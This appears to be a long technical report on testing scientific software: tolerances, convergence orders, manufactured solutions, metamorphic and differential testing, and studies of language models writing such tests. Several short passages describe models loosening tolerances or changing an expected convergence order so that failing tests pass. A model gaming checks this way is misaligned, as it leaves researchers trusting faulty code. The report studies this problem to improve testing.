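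Scientists also set tolerances too tightly. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked the test problems of SciCode, a benchmark of research programming tasks, and classified 262 defects. Thirteen were overly strict tolerances, including a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵, which allows two results to be only a few representable numbers apart. Another 22 were tests that depended on a particular sequence of random numbers or a similar detail. One of these tested a random simulation of the helium atom, and the researchers replaced it with a check that the mean energy is within 0.05 hartree, or about 1.7 per cent, of the known value. Correcting all the defects raised AI models' scores on individual steps from 45–60 per cent to 84–98 per cent, although most of the defects did not involve tolerances or randomness.

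Dutta and colleagues examined 75 reports and code changes in which machine-learning developers had repaired flaky tests. The cause was randomness in the algorithm in 45 of them, while only five involved floating-point problems. The most common repair was to adjust the threshold, but a threshold loose enough that the test never fails may also accept faulty code.

Xia and colleagues built a tool that runs the original program and a set of mutants many times, then chooses the limit that detects the most mutants while correct code still passes at least 99 per cent of the time. Of 87 tests with random output from 22 projects, 23 had limits that were looser than necessary. Tightening them raised the mutation score by an average of 15.76 percentage points. A 99 per cent pass rate would still be too low for a large suite, because 100 tests that each passed at that rate would produce at least one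 false alarm in 63 per cent of runs.

Tests of programs with random output are often more stable than theory suggests. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) describes 123 tests of statistical models, most of which are flaky in theory. Only six were flaky in practice, and all six involved very complex models.

### What language models choose

Researchers have published very little about how language models choose tolerances. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) provides one of the few counts, reporting over-permissive assertions in 11 of 249 runs in which an agent had submitted incorrect engineering code. The count covers only failed runs, so it does not show how often models choose a poor tolerance in general.

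Evidence on flaky tests is also limited. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) notes that earlier studies of test generators mention flaky tests but do not establish how common they are. In one example, GPT-4o wrote a test that gave an object a random value. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) warns that generated assertions for machine-learning code become flaky if the generator ignores randomness.

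The repair loop of an ordinary test generator can also lead a model to choose loose tolerances. When the solver is missing its exponent, `test_from_formula` fails because the middle cell is 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the model replaces `==` with a comparison with an absolute tolerance of 0.3, the test passes and the generator keeps it, with the correct expected row unchanged.

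## Checking a program against exact solutions and expected convergence rates

No single tolerance separates error caused by a fault from approximation error, because either can be large or small. On a finer grid, though, approximation error shrinks at a rate that can be calculated in advance, while error from a fault often stays the same or grows. A test can therefore run the program on two or more grids, compare each result with an exact solution, and check whether the error falls at the expected rate.

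### The heat solver on two grids

Suppose the ring has length 1 and starts with the temperatures sin(2πx). Differentiating this wave twice with respect to x multiplies it by −4π², so under the heat equation the temperature at each point changes at a rate of −4π²D times its current value. The wave therefore keeps its shape while its height falls as exp(−4π²Dt). With D = 1, the height at time 0.05 is 0.1389, the exact value from the previous section.

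The observed convergence order measures how quickly the program's error falls:

```
observed order = log2(error on a grid / error on a grid twice as fine)
```

If the error is proportional to dx to the power p, halving dx divides the error by 2 to the power p, and the formula returns p. The heat solver should have an order of 2. Its spatial error is proportional to dx², and its time-stepping error is proportional to dt. Keeping r at 0.25 makes dt proportional to dx² as well, so the total error should fall to about a quarter each time the number of cells doubles.

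```python
def error(n):
    dx = 1 / n
    dt = 0.25 * dx**2
    start = [math.sin(2 * math.pi * i * dx) for i in range(n)]
    end = run(start, D=1.0, dx=dx, dt=dt, steps=round(0.05 / dt))
    decay = math.exp(-4 * math.pi**2 * 0.05)
    return math.sqrt(2/n * sum((b - decay*a)**2 for a, b in zip(start, end)))

def test_convergence_order():
    order = math.log2(error(10) / error(20))
    assert 1.9 < order < 2.1
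```

The last line of `error` takes a scaled average over all the cells, which equals the error in the wave's height if the wave has kept its shape. The coarse run takes 20 steps and the fine run 80. The table gives the results for the correct solver and for three faults from earlier sections.

| Program | Error on 10 cells | Error on 20 cells | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solver | 0.00456 | 0.00113 | 2.01 |
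| Solver without the exponent | 0.69 | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| Solver with zeros at the join of the ring | 0.084 | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| Solver that stops one step early | 0.0096 | 0.0023 | 2.05 |

Dividing by dx instead of dx² makes the result worse as the grid is refined. The mistake has the same effect as multiplying D by dx, so the simulated heat spreads half as fast each time the cell width is halved, and would hardly spread at all on a very fine grid.

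The fault at the join is harder to notice from one run because the error still falls on the finer grid, but it falls too slowly, as the order of 0.9 shows. The sine wave almost hides this fault because the correct temperature at the join is always zero and the faulty program puts a zero right beside it. With a cosine wave, which is warmest at the join, the error would hardly shrink.

The test accepts the solver that stops one step early. Stopping early causes a timing error of dt, which shrinks in proportion to dx², as the approximation error does. The faulty program therefore converges to the right answer at the expected rate, but with about twice the error it should have. The stricter test from the previous section, based on the solver's own formula, would catch the fault.

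A programmer also has to know which order to expect, which can depend on the settings. With r = 1/6, the leading errors in space and time cancel for this solver, and the order rises to 4. A test that required order 2 would then reject correct code. The time step also has to shrink fast enough as the grid is refined. Halving dt whenever dx halves would double r each time, and `run` would soon stop with an error.

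### Comparing grids without an exact solution

When no exact solution is available, a common substitute is to compare the program's results on successively finer grids. *CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025) used such a test on solvers that 16 language models had written for five families of equations. A solver passed if the difference between its results on one grid and the next shrank as the grid became finer. The study also compared the solvers' output with reference solutions.

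This check, often called self-convergence, can show that a program is settling on an answer, but the answer may be wrong. For example, when the heat solver without the exponent goes from 10 to 20 cells, its final wave height changes by 0.081, and the next two doublings change it by 0.045 and 0.024. The differences are shrinking towards zero, so the program passes, even though it is converging on a wave that never decays. These differences imply an order of about 0.9 instead of 2, which suggests an error. But a correct program that used a first-order method would give a similar figure, so the order helps only if the tester knows which method the program should use.

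The results of Li and colleagues also show why a pass rate alone is a poor measure of solver quality. Only 8.6 per cent of GPT-4o mini's solvers failed the convergence test, largely because the model kept to simple first-order methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 wrote many more higher-order solvers, which are more accurate on a fine grid but easier to get wrong. Failure rates also varied between equations, averaging 60.5 per cent for compressible flow, in which the density of the fluid can change.

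### Manufactured solutions

Most equations that scientists solve by computer have no known exact solution for the cases of interest. The method of manufactured solutions avoids this difficulty by choosing the solution first and then changing the problem to fit it. Roache did much to popularise the method, and Kambiz Salari and Patrick Knupp wrote a detailed guide to it at Sandia National Laboratories in 2000. For the heat equation, it works like this:

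1. Choose a smooth function as the solution, such as u = sin(2πx) exp(−t). It does not have to be physically realistic.
2. Put the function into the equation. The left-hand side, ∂u/∂t, is −sin(2πx) exp(−t). The right-hand side, D ∂²u/∂x², is −4π²D sin(2πx) exp(−t). In general the two are not equal.
3. Add a source term to the right-hand side that makes up the difference: s = ∂u/∂t − D ∂²u/∂x² = (4π²D − 1) sin(2πx) exp(−t).
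4. Run the program with this source term, using the chosen function for the starting values and for any boundary values.
5. Compare the output with the chosen function on several grids, and calculate the observed order.

The source adds heat at some points of the ring and removes it at others, so that the wave decays as exp(−t) instead of at its natural rate. The heat solver has no input for a source, so a programmer would have to add one and make each step add dt × s to every cell. With D = 1, r = 0.25 and a final time of 0.05, the errors are 0.0281 on 10 cells and 0.0069 on 20, which gives a convergence order of 2.03. Without the exponent, the errors are 1.59 and 1.74.

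The exact solution for the ring was already known, so this method was unnecessary there. It becomes useful when the equation is more complicated. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, applied it to programs they had collected as examples for training a language model to write solvers. The collection covers 71 numerical methods for eight families of equations. Because a faulty example could have taught the model to repeat the fault, they checked the examples for self-convergence, compared some with published results, and ran manufactured solutions where they could.

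One test problem was Burgers' equation, a simple model of flow in which steep fronts can form. The manufactured solution was a sine wave travelling at constant speed. Two first-order methods had observed orders of 0.99 and 1.00, and three second-order methods had observed orders between 1.97 and 1.99. A sixth method, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, was so accurate that its error had stopped shrinking, so a meaningful order could not be calculated.

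Another problem concerned fluid seeping through porous ground. Here the researchers also manufactured the permeability, which measures how easily the fluid passes, and made it vary from place to place to test the code that handles this variation. The error fell from 0.00112 on a grid with 16 cells per side to 0.0000175 on a grid with 128, a convergence order of 2.00.

Cai and colleagues point out that manufactured solutions detect wrong signs and mistakes in difference formulas that self-convergence tests cannot. A program with such a mistake may be solving a different equation consistently, in which case its results agree with each other on fine grids but do not approach the chosen solution.

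### Mistakes that an exact solution leaves hidden

A test against an exact solution checks only the code it runs, and only under the conditions the solution describes. The sine wave on the ring never triggers the error for large time steps. If the solver also had an option for insulated ends, the test would not reach that code either. A fault can also be in code that runs but have no effect on the result. For example, a test with a constant D doesn't show how the program would handle a D that varies.

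Hamdi and colleagues describe a case of this in a program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for materials that stretch a great deal. The program matched the exact solution for a uniform deformation to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but it failed under other loads and on other meshes. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, tested it further and found, among other things, that moving the whole boundary by the same distance did not move an interior point correctly. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and corrected it.

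Errors that shrink faster than the main approximation error are also hard to detect. Suppose a mistake in the heat solver added an error proportional to dx⁴. The observed order would still approach 2, because the dx² error is much larger on a fine grid. Such a mistake may be harmless in ordinary use, since it barely changes the answer.

Manufactured solutions are nearly always smooth, but many simulations contain jumps, such as shock waves or sharp borders between materials, where the derivatives in the source term do not exist. Methods designed for shocks usually switch to a cruder formula near a jump, so their order of accuracy drops there even when the code is correct. The smooth travelling wave that Cai and colleagues used for Burgers' equation is therefore weak evidence about steep fronts, which are the reason for using several of those methods.

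Some scientific programs contain no differential equation, so a tester has nothing into which to substitute a chosen solution. Examples include a simulation in which individual people infect each other at random and a routine that looks up a material's properties in a table. If a larger program combines such parts with an equation solver, a manufactured solution can verify only the solver.

### What a language model can contribute

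Much of the work is routine algebra and programming, which suits language models. A model can propose a solution, derive the source term, add an input for that term to the program and write the test that calculates the order of convergence. The algebra gets long for systems of several equations, and both people and models make mistakes in it, but a computer can check it exactly.

Suppose the metal of the ring conducts heat better in some places than in others, with D = 2 + cos(2πx). The equation is then ∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x (D ∂u/∂x), and the derivative on the outside also acts on D. A model that treats D as a constant will leave out a term, and its source will be wrong by 2π² sin(4πx) exp(−t). The following check uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and assumes that the model has proposed the correct source:

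```python
from sympy import symbols, sin, cos, exp, pi, diff, simplify

x, t = symbols("x t")
D = 2 + cos(2*pi*x)
u = sin(2*pi*x) * exp(-t)
proposed = (8*pi**2 * (1 + cos(2*pi*x)) - 1) * sin(2*pi*x) * exp(-t)

assert simplify(diff(u, t) - diff(D * diff(u, x), x) - proposed) == 0
```

The last line works out the source from the equation and subtracts the model's version. If the model had left out the term, the difference would not be zero and the check would fail. Without this check, the wrong source would make a correct solver fail the convergence test, and a programmer might waste days looking for a bug in the solver. If the solver had the same mistake as the source, the convergence test would pass despite the error.

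SymPy cannot check whether the equation in the last line is the one the scientist meant to solve. If a model takes the equation from a faulty program, the test can be worthless even when the algebra is correct. The equation should come from the scientist or a published derivation, and a person should compare it with the line of code. In 28.5 per cent of the 249 failed runs that Hamdi and colleagues analysed, the agent's code and its own checks shared an error or an untested assumption.

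A person who knows the method should also confirm the expected order, because when a test measures an order of 1, a model can easily "repair" it by changing the expected order to 1. Someone who knows the program should check that the chosen solution exercises every term and boundary condition that matters. A function such as u = x would be a poor choice for most heat solvers because its second derivative is zero, so the test could pass even if the diffusion term were missing.

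*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks the equation more directly. It works with MOOSE, a simulation framework in which each object in an input file adds a known term to the equation. The tool reads these terms from the file, assembles the equation and compares it with the intended one, without running the simulation. This would expose a missing or wrong term even if no test covered it, though the tool relies on MOOSE to calculate each term correctly. Like a manufactured solution, the tool can mislead when the specification is wrong. If an AI model misread the request and its version served as the intended equation, the tool's feedback could carry the error into the code.

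### Evidence from models and benchmarks

There is little direct evidence on how well language models produce manufactured solutions or convergence tests. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) reviews dozens of systems and describes one agent that does both. The agent receives a detailed derivation and code for a simple equation and adapts them to a new one. It then writes symbolic code for a manufactured solution and its source term, and runs a convergence study on the new solver. The review doesn't report how often the agent's source terms or conclusions were right, so the example shows only that an agent can carry out the steps.

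Benchmarks more often use manufactured solutions to grade solvers that models have written. The largest of these is *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), which contains 645 problems, most built from manufactured solutions. The model receives the equation with its source term and boundary values, but not the chosen solution. Its program must run, match the hidden solution to within ten times the error of a baseline solver (or one part in a million, if that is larger), and finish within three times the baseline's running time.

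With one attempt per problem, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 54.1 per cent of the problems for DOLFINx, a Python library for solving such equations. GPT-5.4 solved 46.0 per cent, and 59.8 per cent when it had three attempts and was given the error messages or the stage at which its program had failed. For another library, Firedrake, 40.2 per cent of Gemini's programs ran but were too inaccurate to pass, so a test that only checked whether a program ran would have accepted them.

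These figures measure how well models write solvers, and a model that writes a good solver may still write a poor test. *PDEAgent-Bench* also does not test convergence, because it measures the error of a single submitted result. A program with a fault that lowers its order of convergence could pass if its grid was fine enough and it finished in time.

*MOOSEnger* (2026), which presents an agent that writes input files for MOOSE, includes a smaller benchmark of ten manufactured problems on a square. The prompts provide each source term ready to copy into the file, so the benchmark does not test whether the agent can derive one. It checks both the numerical error and whether the file matches the requested problem, which is sensible because a file could give accurate numbers and still leave out something the user asked for.

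Wan and colleagues also describe CFDLLMBench, which checks whether generated programs converge on 24 one- and two-dimensional problems. They found no benchmark that evaluates a model from choosing a method to verifying the final result. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) requires models to write tests for engineering code. Hamdi and colleagues extended it but left checks based on known solutions and convergence studies to future work. A suitable experiment would give a model an equation and a set of solvers, some with planted faults, and count how often the model's convergence tests rejected the faulty solvers and accepted the rest.

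## Checking relations between several runs

Convergence tests need an exact solution or a known order, and many scientific programs have neither. A tester may still know how two results should be related. For example, a program might count how many fragments of genetic material, called reads, come from each gene in a sample. Nobody knows the right counts for a real sample, but if a tester duplicates all the reads from one gene, the count for that gene should double. *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* gives this as an example of a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the outputs of two or more related runs.

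T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu introduced metamorphic testing in 1998. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, divide it into four steps:

1. Choose a source input, for example at random or from real data.
2. Change it in the way the relation prescribes, to get a follow-up input.
3. Run the program on both inputs.
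4. Check whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

If the outputs of several runs violate a valid relation, at least one output is wrong, but the test does not show which. Testers can apply one relation to thousands of inputs because they don't have to work out the expected result for any of them.

### Relations for the heat solver

Four relations follow directly from the solver's formula:

- **Conserved total.** The temperatures add up to the same number after any number of steps. In the sum of the brackets over all cells, each temperature appears twice with a plus sign and once multiplied by −2, so everything cancels.
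- **Linearity.** Doubling every starting temperature doubles every final one, and the result for the sum of two rows is the sum of their results.
- **Mirror symmetry.** Reversing the starting row reverses the final row.
- **Shift.** Moving every starting temperature two cells around the ring moves the result by two cells.

Strictly speaking, the first rule applies to a single run, but it links two runs if the test compares the totals after 10 and 20 steps. The shift test can use `==` because the program does the same arithmetic in different cells. The mirror test needs a small tolerance because reversing the row changes the order of the additions.

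All four relations hold for the solver that divides by dx instead of dx². That fault multiplies r by dx, and the relations are true for every value of r, so no choice of starting row will reveal it.

Only a relation that involves dx can reveal it. If a tester halves dx and quarters dt, the correct r = D dt / dx² stays the same, and so does the result after a given number of steps. Physically, heat takes a quarter of the time to spread half as far.

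```python
def test_scaling():
    u = [0, 0, 1, 0, 0]
    source = run(u, D=1.0, dx=1.0, dt=0.25, steps=1)
    follow_up = run(u, D=1.0, dx=0.5, dt=0.0625, steps=1)
    assert source == follow_up
```

The correct solver returns the same row both times. Without the exponent, r in the second run is half its value in the first, so the rows differ and the test fails, even though it contains no expected row.

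Another relation compares one long run with two shorter ones. Running the solver for 10 steps, then for 10 more from the result, should give the same temperatures as running it for 20. The table shows how the six relations perform on three faults from earlier sections. The starting row is uneven, with some heat at the join of the ring.

| Relation | No exponent | Zeros at the join | Stops one step early |
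|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved total | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Linearity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Mirror symmetry | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Shift | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Halve dx, quarter dt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| One long run, two short runs | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The last relation detects the early stop because the two short runs lose two steps in total and the long run loses only one. The convergence test in the previous section missed this fault. Linearity and mirror symmetry detect none of the three faults, but the mirror test would detect a solver that subtracts one neighbour instead of adding it.

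All six relations in the table can hold despite a gross error. If `step` subtracts the bracket instead of adding it, heat flows from cold cells to warm ones, and [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] becomes [0, −0.25, 1.5, −0.25, 0]. Every relation still holds. A seventh rule, that the warmest cell never gets warmer, would expose this fault. But if `run` used 2D where it should use D, heat would spread twice as fast and all seven rules would hold. Comparing the output with a hand calculation or an exact solution would reveal that mistake.

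A correct program must satisfy every valid relation, but satisfying one never proves that a program is correct, and the faults a tester can find depend on the relations chosen. General rules such as symmetry and conservation are easy to think of, and coding agents tend to rely on them when they test engineering code, but they are a weak check on whether the program has the right coefficients. The semantic mutation score proposed by Li and colleagues is one way to find out which kinds of fault a set of relations misses.

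### Where language models find relations

The main obstacle to metamorphic testing is thinking of the relations. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies that combine the technique with language models, many of which use a model to propose relations. In an early trial on nine programs, ChatGPT proposed some correct relations, including ones for programs that nobody had tested this way, but many of its suggestions were vague or wrong. A later study of 37 programs found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also proposed relations that human testers had overlooked.

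The most encouraging result in the review comes from a thermal-hydraulic safety program. The researchers explained metamorphic testing in the prompt, had the model check its proposals against rules from the field, and revised the prompt after feedback from experts. The model found all 44 relations the experts had identified, and 24 more. This is good evidence that a model can contribute ideas in a technical field, though the method included expert feedback.

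Manuals are a natural source of these relations because they describe, independently of the code, what a program should do. For example, according to the manual of SWMM, a storm-water model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the flow through one type of pump is proportional to its speed setting, and the head (the height to which it can lift water) is proportional to the square of that setting. Doubling the setting should therefore double the flow and quadruple the head.

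*Variable Discovery with Large Language Models for Metamorphic Testing of Scientific Software* (Tsigkanos, Rani and colleagues, 2023) automated only the first part of this work, listing the input and output variables. Two researchers had earlier spent 40 hours on that task. The system converts each page of a manual to text, gives it to a small open model, GPT-J-6B, with three labelled examples, and collects the variables from the model's output. It processed the 353-page SWMM manual in 19 minutes, not counting the conversion to text.

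On three manuals, the system found the exact names of 33 to 58 per cent of the variables, or 58 to 83 per cent if partial names count. It also reported many words that were not variables. Tsigkanos and colleagues give an accuracy of about 90 per cent, but that figure includes every ordinary word the model correctly ignored. For SWMM, a program that named no variables would have scored about as well. The model is now very old, and a current one would probably do much better. The study did not derive relations or look for faults.

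Lin, Peng and colleagues (2021) had already attempted the next step for SWMM. Their method searches posts on the program's user forum for associations between variables, turns these into relations and checks the relations against existing regression tests.

A formal specification provides more detail than a manual. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticMeta, a tool for testing simulation models that companies exchange as runnable packages, often without readable source code. One agent extracts requirements from the specification and variables from the interface description. A second proposes relations, and a third corrects or rejects them. Further agents write and check the tests, and an ordinary program runs them.

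The researchers tried AgenticMeta on a model of the system that cools the lubricating oil of a ship's engine. One relation is that if the engine load rises and the other inputs stay the same, the oil should eventually get warmer. In ten sessions with GPT-5.4-mini, the tool produced about 16 relations and 56 tests per session and covered 60 per cent of the extracted requirements. Many of the remaining requirements were too general or concerned outputs that the available inputs could not control.

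A specialist judged the relations meaningful and consistent with the specification. Even so, 26 per cent of the tests failed on a simulation that the researchers considered correct, and the failure rate ranged from 8 to 47 per cent between sessions. In several failed tests, an output first moved in the expected direction but then settled at a level that did not meet the test's condition. A controller in the model adjusts a valve to keep the oil at a set temperature, so a generally correct prediction can easily be wrong about timing or size.

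Kulshreshtha and colleagues altered the recorded outputs, for example by mirroring a curve, instead of looking for real faults. The relations detected 56 per cent of these changes. This measures how sensitive the relations are to odd-looking output, but a wrong equation inside the unit might produce a smooth curve, which the relations could miss.

### Relations from code and from behaviour

Many programs have no detailed specification, but their code often contains pairs of functions with related behavior. For example, if one function encrypts a text and another decrypts it, decrypting the encrypted text should return the original. *MR-COUPLER* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses such pairs to test Java code. Given a function to test, the tool searches the same class for others with similar names and data types, shared calls or shared stored data, which narrows about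 30 candidates to 7 on average. A language model then writes tests for each pair and adds ten more inputs for each relation.

The researchers tried the tool with four models on 100 functions from open-source projects. Depending on the model, 72 to 85 per cent of the tests were valid, meaning that they linked two calls and passed on the current version of the project. Passing does not prove that a relation is true, so two people also inspected one test for each function. They judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect, and could not decide about the other 3.

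With the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, the method's tests exposed 22 of 50 real faults. When the researchers simply asked the same model for metamorphic tests, those tests exposed 7. The 50 faults suit the method, because developers' own metamorphic tests can reveal all of them. Many of the faults the method missed were in specialised code, where the function alone did not show what the developers had intended, as is often the case in scientific code.

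The tool also needs a suitable partner function. In `heat.py`, it would probably pair `step` with `run`, because one calls the other, and propose that a run of one step should give the same result as a single call of `step` with the same r. The model has to calculate r itself to write this test. The test exposes the fault if the model uses D dt / dx² and a dx other than 1, but passes if the model copies the faulty line from `run`.

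Other methods learn relations from a program's behaviour. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) proposes machine learning for this purpose, and suggests that relations based on physical symmetries could transfer from one ocean model to another. Transfer would be valuable because a relation learned from a program's own behaviour includes that program's faults. Tsigkanos and colleagues point out that such relations are suitable only for regression testing. For example, a method that learned from the solver without the exponent could infer that halving both dx and dt leaves the result unchanged, and the corrected solver would then fail the test.

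Refining the relations in rounds gives a scientist a chance to prevent this. The process starts with general relations and a record of the program's inputs and outputs. A model checker systematically searches a simplified model of the program for patterns that the runs have missed and for relations that may fail. The scientist confirms or corrects the relations before the next round. On a chemistry library, three rounds were enough to find several relations specific to chemistry.

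### Relations that do not hold

An invalid relation makes correct code fail the test. Often the relation is nearly right and needs only a restriction on its inputs. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small calculator. Multiplying two non-negative numbers by a constant greater than 1 should increase their sum, but if both numbers are zero, it stays at zero. In the paper's trial with random digits, this exception accounted for 1 per cent of the cases.

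Their method runs the program on random inputs, records when each relation fails, and searches the record for rules that link the failures to the inputs. A tester can then decide whether to exclude those inputs. This works well for the calculator, but it could also hide a fault. If the heat solver has zeros at the join, the shift relation fails only when there is heat near the join. The resulting rule might lead the tester to exclude such rows, even though they are the ones that reveal the fault.

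MR-Coupler filters relations by running each test, with all its extra inputs, on the original program and on a mutant, which is a damaged copy of it. It keeps the test if more inputs pass on the original than on the mutant, or if all inputs pass on both. A true relation should fit the original better than the mutant. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the encryption relation passes for 80 per cent of inputs on the original and 20 per cent on the mutant, so the tool keeps it. An invalid relation passes for 20 per cent on the original and 100 per cent on a mutant, so the tool rejects it.

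With the best model, this filter reduced false alarms from 9.4 to 5.5 per cent of the tests that ran, but it also reduced the number of real faults found from 24 to 22. The filter discards any relation that fails on every input on both versions, whether the relation is wrong or has found a fault in the original. On the solver without the exponent, the relation that halves dx and quarters dt fails for every starting row except a completely even one, so the filter would probably remove it. Generators that keep only passing tests have a more severe form of this problem.

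Scientific programs have a further source of invalid relations. A law can be true of an equation and false of the program that approximates it. Under the heat equation, the temperature at a given time does not depend on how anyone divides the time into steps. With D and dx both 1, the solver can reach time 0.5 in one step or two:

```
one step,  dt = 0.5:   [0,      0.5,  0,     0.5,  0     ]
two steps, dt = 0.25:  [0.0625, 0.25, 0.375, 0.25, 0.0625]
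```

The middle cell is 0 in one run and 0.375 in the other, although both runs apply the formula correctly. Symmetries can fail in the same way. The equation for heat in a flat plate is the same in every direction, but a square grid matches itself only after quarter turns. If the starting pattern is turned by 30 degrees, the result will therefore differ slightly from the original result turned by 30 degrees.

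As with expected values, a tester can derive a relation from the program's formula, or take it from the equation the formula approximates and set a tolerance that covers the approximation error. A language model that takes its relations from physics textbooks may not distinguish between the formula and the equation, so a tester should check which one a proposed relation describes.

### Optimisation models, where relations can be proved

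In optimisation, many relations between runs are mathematically certain to hold. An optimisation model defines a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as cost or profit, and the limits a plan must respect. A solver then finds the best plan. Language models can write optimisation models from a text description, but the result may run without error and still describe the wrong problem.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests optimization models written by an LLM by changing the numbers in the problem description. Each number's role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, determines how the best value can respond. Suppose a delivery company gets more trucks. Every plan that was possible before is still possible, so the best profit cannot fall. If the model's best profit does fall, the model must be wrong.

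These tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. Li and Hai compared them with an earlier method that cuts a capacity to a thousandth and reports a fault if the best value changes by less than 5 per cent. That method flagged 54.9 per cent of the same correct models, because a capacity may have little effect when another limit is tighter. The new tests detected 56.1 per cent of planted errors of the main kinds. They also detected 40.4 per cent of the errors that left the best value correct, which a comparison with a known answer would miss.

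Li and Hai also prove that their tests cannot detect certain errors. A model that wrongly multiplies one number by a constant factor, as in a unit error, passes every test that changes only one number. It passes because, like the heat solver with 2D in place of D, it behaves like a correct program with a different input.

Swapping two sets of input numbers and comparing the results can sometimes reveal the mistake. Suppose a company needs ten units in total of two interchangeable products, one costing 2 euros per unit and the other 3. The lowest total cost is 20 euros, and swapping the prices should not change it. If the model wrongly multiplies the first product's price by 100, it gives 30 euros before the swap and 20 after it.

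Diminishing returns can fail when quantities must be whole numbers, a difficulty much like the one grids cause in physics. If a company can buy fractions of a truck, extra money brings steady or diminishing returns. If it must buy whole trucks at 3 units each, it can buy 0, 0 and 1 trucks with budgets of 1, 2 and 3, so the third unit of money is worth more than the second. Li and Hai therefore apply their test of diminishing returns to a version of the model that allows fractions, for which they can prove the relation.

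The proofs assume that the tester knows the role of each number, but Li and Hai had a language model read the roles from the description, and it misread some. They examined 155 alarms about models that had given the right answer, and traced 23.2 per cent of them to real structural defects. Most of the others arose from misread roles. Even a proved relation can therefore produce a false alarm when a tester applies it to the wrong quantity.

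### Experience with bioinformatics software

Bioinformatics has a longer record with metamorphic testing than most sciences. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) proposed it as a way around the oracle problem. *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* (Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues, 2014) applied it to BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie2, three widely used programs that find where short reads belong in a genome. The study reran each program on slightly modified input files, for example with their contents shuffled.

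According to *BioTester*, studies have found relations that do not consistently hold in widely used programs for aligning reads, detecting genetic variants and predicting what proteins do. The article takes these violations as a sign of hidden faults, which may be right, though some could be harmless. If a read fits two places equally well and the program chooses between them at random, reordering the input can change the choice even when the code is correct. The article also notes that existing methods often cannot locate the cause of a violation.

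Stacy and Hauzel report a clearer benefit in *Metamorphic Testing in Bioinformatics Software*. They tested MetaCompass, which assembles genomes from samples containing many organisms, and found inconsistencies that the developers' standard tests had missed. They concluded that these inconsistencies might be adding noise to the program's results.

*A Tale from the Trenches* (2025) gives the most cautionary account. The researchers tested four programs that predict the growth of an organism, using metamorphic testing and comparing the programs with one another. They found faults, some of which developers confirmed, but the work took much more manual effort than expected. Defining the tests required detailed knowledge of biology, partly because scientists had built many assumptions about natural processes into the programs. The researchers also had to decide, case by case, whether a suspicious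 result came from a fault in the software or from poor data.

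## Comparing with another implementation, an earlier version or a serial run

A heat solver that uses 2D in place of D satisfies every relation in the previous section, because each run contains the same mistake. Someone else's solver would probably not contain it. Differential testing uses such a program as the oracle. The tester gives the same input to two programs that should agree and investigates any difference.

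*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if two implementations of one specification give different outputs, at least one must contain a fault. This holds only if the specification allows a single answer. *CornerCase* (2026), which compares implementations of network protocols, reports that some disagreements come from wrong settings or from behaviour the specification leaves open. Its tool uses a language model to rank the disagreements before people examine them.

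Agreement is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how independent the programs are. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer for one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both programs fail on only one input in a million, so a comparison exposes nearly every failure. If the failures all come from a mistake the programs share, both give the same wrong answers and the comparison exposes none.

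### Nine seismic programs

*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports the classic measurement of disagreement between implementations. Between 1990 and 1994, Hatton compared nine software packages that companies used to search for oil and gas by processing echoes from underground rock. Because the companies were competitors, each had developed its package in secret, largely from the same published algorithms. Each package had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment probably used 150,000.

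A 46-page document specified the order of the processing steps and the value of every setting. The data went through 14 published algorithms, and Hatton compared the packages after each one. After the first step, which only reads the data from tape, the packages agreed to within about 0.001 per cent. They differed by around 8 per cent at the fourth comparison and by around 100 per cent at the last, where a geologist begins to interpret the data. These figures exclude some obvious faults, because Hatton first corrected for recordings that an indexing error had shifted by one or two samples.

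He also compared this loss of accuracy with others that he and his colleagues had measured:

| What differs | Significant figures that agree |
|---|---|
| Only the rounding of single-precision numbers | 6 |
| The computer and compiler, with the same package | 4 |
| The version of one package, as developers keep changing it | 1–2 |
| The package | 1 |

Geologists needed two or three significant figures for some of their conclusions, and an error could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. According to the abstract of the original 1994 paper, reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), the disagreement grew by about 1 per cent for every 4,000 lines of code.

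Hatton attributes the disagreement to software faults. The second row of the table makes hardware and compilers an unlikely explanation. He also reported several discrepancies to the developers, and each time they found a fault and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. He could not do this for every discrepancy, so legitimate differences in method may explain some of the rest. For 20 further algorithms that companies had adapted in their own ways, the disagreement was two to seven times worse.

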